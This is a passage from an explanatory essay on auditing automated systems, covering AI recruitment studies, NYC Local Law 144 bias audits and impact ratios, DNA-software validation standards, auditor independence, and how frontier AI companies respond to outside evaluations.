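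*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) used experiments and follow-up to study a system from the recruitment company micro1 that interviews applicants and writes a report for recruiters. Two of the four authors have ties to the company. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview, and a recruiter saw, at random, either the resulting report or only the résumé and its automated score. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the applicants shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 34 percentage points, so the reports probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

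The second experiment made the AI interview part of an ordinary hiring process with 34,493 applications. About 75% of the applicants invited to the interview didn't complete it. Five months later, the researchers checked LinkedIn, a professional networking site, for new jobs:

| Applicants invited to the AI interview | Reported a new job |
|---|---|
| **Shortlisted by a recruiter** | 41% |
| **Completed the interview and passed** | 23% |
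| **Completed the interview and failed** | 21% |
| **Didn't complete the interview** | 16% |

These results do not show that completing the interview helped people find work, because applicants chose whether to complete it. Aka and colleagues think that those who did were more motivated to find a job. Some people also get jobs without updating LinkedIn. To learn whether the new process helped or harmed applicants, an examiner could compare everyone randomly assigned to it, including those who dropped out, with everyone assigned to the old process.

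Follow-up can also reveal burdens on applicants that a test of the software would miss. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so the 1,108 people who completed it in the first experiment spent about 550 to 740 hours on it in total. Asking applicants about their experience is useful too, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cautions that favourable reactions don't prove that a hiring process is valid, legal or equal in its results.

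An employer can learn about the applicants its screener rejects by letting a random sample of them through. Suppose a supermarket chain's screener rejects 37,500 applicants a year. The chain could interview a random 300 of them without telling the interviewers that the screener had rejected them. If ten turned out to be suitable, the chain could estimate that the screener turns away about 1,250 suitable people a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 600 to 2,300.

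## Audits that meet their standard and still mislead

Most employers will rely on a report that their résumé screener passed an audit, and few will check the screener themselves by interviewing a random sample of the applicants it rejects. The report can be accurate even if the screener treats people badly. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) use the term "audit washing" for an audit that gives false assurance about an inadequate system.

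An audit can meet its standard and still mislead without anyone lying. Suppose the screener rejects most applicants with career gaps, and the vendor still advertises that it passed an audit. The criteria may have been so weak that the auditor only had to "consider" career gaps. The scope may have been so narrow that the auditor only compared men with women. The auditor may have noticed the problem and played it down to keep the vendor's business. Or the auditor may have reported it clearly, and nobody acted. These causes need different remedies. A more precise standard, for example, does little to stop an auditor from playing down problems for fear of losing a client.

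### A standard for DNA software

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as it is if an unknown person did instead. An analyst first has to estimate how many people's DNA the sample contains, and the ratio depends heavily on that estimate. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, announced in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

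A laboratory runs its own tests on such a program before using it in casework. ASB 018, published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues call the tests audits, in Birhane and colleagues' broad sense of the word. The laboratory is a second-party examiner, like an employer who tries the screener before buying it. Judges may still give weight to the standard, as in *U.S. v. Anderson*, where the court counted a program's compliance with this and similar standards in favour of admitting its results.

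Jin and colleagues found five public test reports, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. All five concern STRmix, and together they run to more than 280 pages. The researchers listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, read each requirement as leniently as possible, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. On that reading, all five reports complied. They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and official factsheet, compared those aims with what the laboratories did at five stages, and looked for the wording in the standard that had allowed the differences.

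| Stage | Aim of the standard | What the reports show | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, not an analyst's estimate | The definition of "system" covers only software and hardware |
| **Criteria** | Fix the acceptable level of error beforehand | Results were "high" or "as expected", with no stated limit | Laboratories must "address" accuracy but needn't define what is acceptable |
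| **Testing** | Run repeated tests on a wide range of samples | All five tested accuracy only on samples from one person, among the easiest kind | Studies must be "sufficient", with no minimum number |
| **Judgement** | Decide which kinds of sample the software can't handle | No report called a failure unacceptable or ruled out a kind of sample | "Limitations" has no definition, and laboratories needn't list any |
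| **Reporting** | Let outsiders check and repeat the work | Reports often omitted the range of samples or the exact results | Records are mandatory, but the wording on making them useful to outsiders isn't |

The gap in scope can hide errors. In New York's second report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some true contributors. A laboratory that gives the software the correct number will never see this error. An auditor would make the same mistake by testing the screener on clean text, when real applicants send PDFs that the parser may garble.

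If no one sets an acceptable error rate before testing, no result can count as a failure. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, but a defence lawyer might consider 1.3% far too high. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Its second stated that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory had not tested this.

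Sample sizes also varied. To test how well the software separates contributors from other people, New York's second study used 40 five-person mixtures and Maryland's used 17. If each mixture counts as one test, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence, even if all 17 results were perfect.

The standard also doesn't specify who must do the work. Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that ESR, a developer of the software, submitted the summary and data files.

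A similar standard for hiring software might require an auditor to "consider the effect of career gaps", and the auditor could comply by writing one sentence. A better standard would require the auditor to test at least 300 pairs of résumés, one in each pair with a gap and one without, report the difference in pass rates, and state whether it exceeds 3 percentage points. The auditor could still choose poor résumés, but a reader could tell whether the software had passed.

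Five reports can't show how often laboratories fall short. Jin and colleagues expect about 100 such reports to exist, and the laboratories that publish theirs voluntarily may differ from the rest. The study suggests that these laboratories could have complied with the standard without changing much. It doesn't show that the standard made testing worse, because three of the five reports predate it and only the Maryland laboratory claims to have followed it. The researchers deliberately read the requirements leniently, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software, which gives them experience but also a professional stake in the subject.

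### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 has much more precise criteria. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor's main task is a calculation that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out in its rules. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor finds the share of people the tool selects in each sex and race or ethnicity category, then compares it with the share in the most selected category:

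**impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category**

The auditor must also do this for combinations such as Black women, as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains. Suppose 1,000 people in four such categories apply through the screener:

| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
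| **White men** | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |
| **White women** | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| **Black men** | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| **Black women** | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

The screener passes 26% of all men and 28% of all women, for a ratio of 0.93. It passes 25% of all Black applicants and 27.5% of all white applicants, for a ratio of 0.91. Both ratios are above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But Black women pass at two-thirds the rate of white women, a gap that is visible only when race and sex are combined. Chance could explain some of this gap, because the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.01.

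An auditor can calculate every ratio correctly and still learn nothing about whether the screener picks suitable applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 20 of each are suitable, and the screener passes 25 of each. The ratio of their selection rates is 1.00. But if the 25 men include 18 of the suitable ones and the 25 women include only 5, the screener passes 90% of the suitable men and 25% of the suitable women.

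A ratio of selection rates can also make a large difference in rejections look small. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

Under Local Law 144, the auditor may leave out of the calculation any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. That makes sense for a small employer, where one or two decisions could change the ratio greatly. But for a supermarket chain with 50,000 applications a year, the auditor could leave out a group of 900 people, which is enough to estimate a pass rate of 25% to within about 3 percentage points. The audit also doesn't have to measure bias by age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that the first American settlement over algorithmic bias in hiring concerned a system that rejected older applicants.

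Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and comply. Other discrimination laws still apply.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023 and searched for the required audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%), with 11 employers publishing both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

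These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool alone, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the screener's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply, while another employer using the same screener might need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check such answers, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

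The 4.6% may even be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits.

The published results looked very good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. (The study also states that 96% of published reports had ratios above the threshold, which doesn't match its own counts.) Even a fair tool should produce some low ratios by chance. If every applicant has a 25% chance of passing, a group of 100 people will have a ratio below 0.8 about 10% of the time, assuming the comparison group's rate is exactly 25%. Ratios for larger groups vary less, so the 2.3% figure doesn't prove that employers hid bad results.

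There is also evidence that some employers withheld audits with low ratios. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools have ratios below 0.8, and several auditing firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories before the students began their search, for reasons the researchers don't know.

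An employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it. Publishing could supply evidence for a federal discrimination case, while the city's penalty for withholding it is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The employer also has to consider how likely the city is to notice the omission.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, which called the enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline,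 and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP.

By then, the Comptroller was checking an agency that had checked the employers' published audits of the tools. Lam and colleagues cite Michael Power's term for this, the "regress of mistrust", in which people rely on an organisation's auditors instead of the organisation itself, and the auditors then need auditing too. The extra check was useful here, because the DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the DCWP to enforce more aggressively across all its work, with more money and staff.

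### Auditors who need the client

New York's rules on independence are stricter than many. As American Legal Publishing reproduces them, they disqualify an auditor who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the employer can still choose and pay an auditor who meets these conditions, and can pick someone else the next year.

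The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to commission a yearly audit from an outside firm that they chose and paid themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly moved about half of 473 such plants to a system that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Under the new system, other technicians also measured some of the same emissions again to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

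Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

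The random assignment makes this strong evidence that auditors' incentives affected both their reports and the plants' behaviour. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of changing only who pays. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they were fairly easy to arrange because a second technician can hold a probe in the same chimney. An examiner could likewise recalculate a screener's impact ratios from the employer's files, but would find it much harder to recheck an auditor's opinion that the vendor had "considered" career gaps.

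Many outside evaluators of the most capable AI models also depend on the companies they examine. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents companies publish about their models. The companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received funding from companies whose models they helped evaluate. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a company may need its permission to examine its next model.

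Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, but a company could use the same control to remove an embarrassing result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a developer could remove confidential, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Someone other than the developer would still need to see the removed passages to confirm that they met this rule.

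### What companies do with findings

An honest report changes nothing unless someone acts on it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public evidence that AI companies respond to what outsiders find. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks.

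For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was something like a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 risks counted in the 86%, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reasons for silence, such as not drawing attackers' attention to a weakness. But a customer who reads about a fault and hears nothing more can't tell whether it has been fixed.

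A public response would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a developer could state which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each and when it expects to finish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would also have the outside examiner retest the system after a fix and check for new faults that the fix may have caused. If the screener's vendor removes a penalty for career gaps, the auditor could resubmit the original pairs of résumés and add new ones, in case the vendor adjusted the model to suit the old ones. The auditor should also measure the hit rate again, because retraining may have lowered it.

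*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also describes an option in which evaluators announce that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, but publish no findings. It accepts that this gives the public only limited assurance. Even this may overstate the assurance, because a company could truthfully advertise an independent review that had found many serious faults.

### The case for a narrow audit

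A defender of narrow audits can reply that every useful check has limits and that the problem is hiding them. Lam and colleagues want the scope of an audit to be precise and narrow, partly because people can then compare audits and judge how well auditors perform. The impact ratio has this advantage because two auditors with the same data and categories should get the same result. An employer also can't dismiss a ratio of 0.67 by calling it "expected".

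Cases about DNA software show how a stated limit can protect people. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range for which the laboratories had shown acceptable performance. A report that only advises analysts to be careful with difficult samples gives a judge much less basis for deciding whether to trust a result.

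The reply works only if readers learn the limits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that every evaluation produce a public statement with required sections on its boundaries, overall result and limitations. For the screener, the statement might read, "We compared the pass rates of applicants by sex and race for the version in use in March. We did not examine age, disability, or whether the applicants who passed were suitable." A vendor could still shorten this to "independently audited" in its advertising. The auditor's contract could require the vendor to quote the limits wherever it mentions the result.

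Replacing narrow audits with open-ended assessments wouldn't remove the problem. A company that commissions an assessment can influence which harms it covers, what the system is compared with and how much weight each result gets. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Companies can also ignore assessments. The findings that the Belfer Center counted came from evaluations, which measure risks, and most of the serious findings drew no documented response.

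A narrow audit at least produces a statement that someone can prove wrong. If an auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.91 for Black women and the correct figure is 0.67, anyone with the data can show the error. But if an assessor ranks career gaps eleventh out of twelve risks, an applicant rejected because of a gap will find it hard to prove the ranking wrong.
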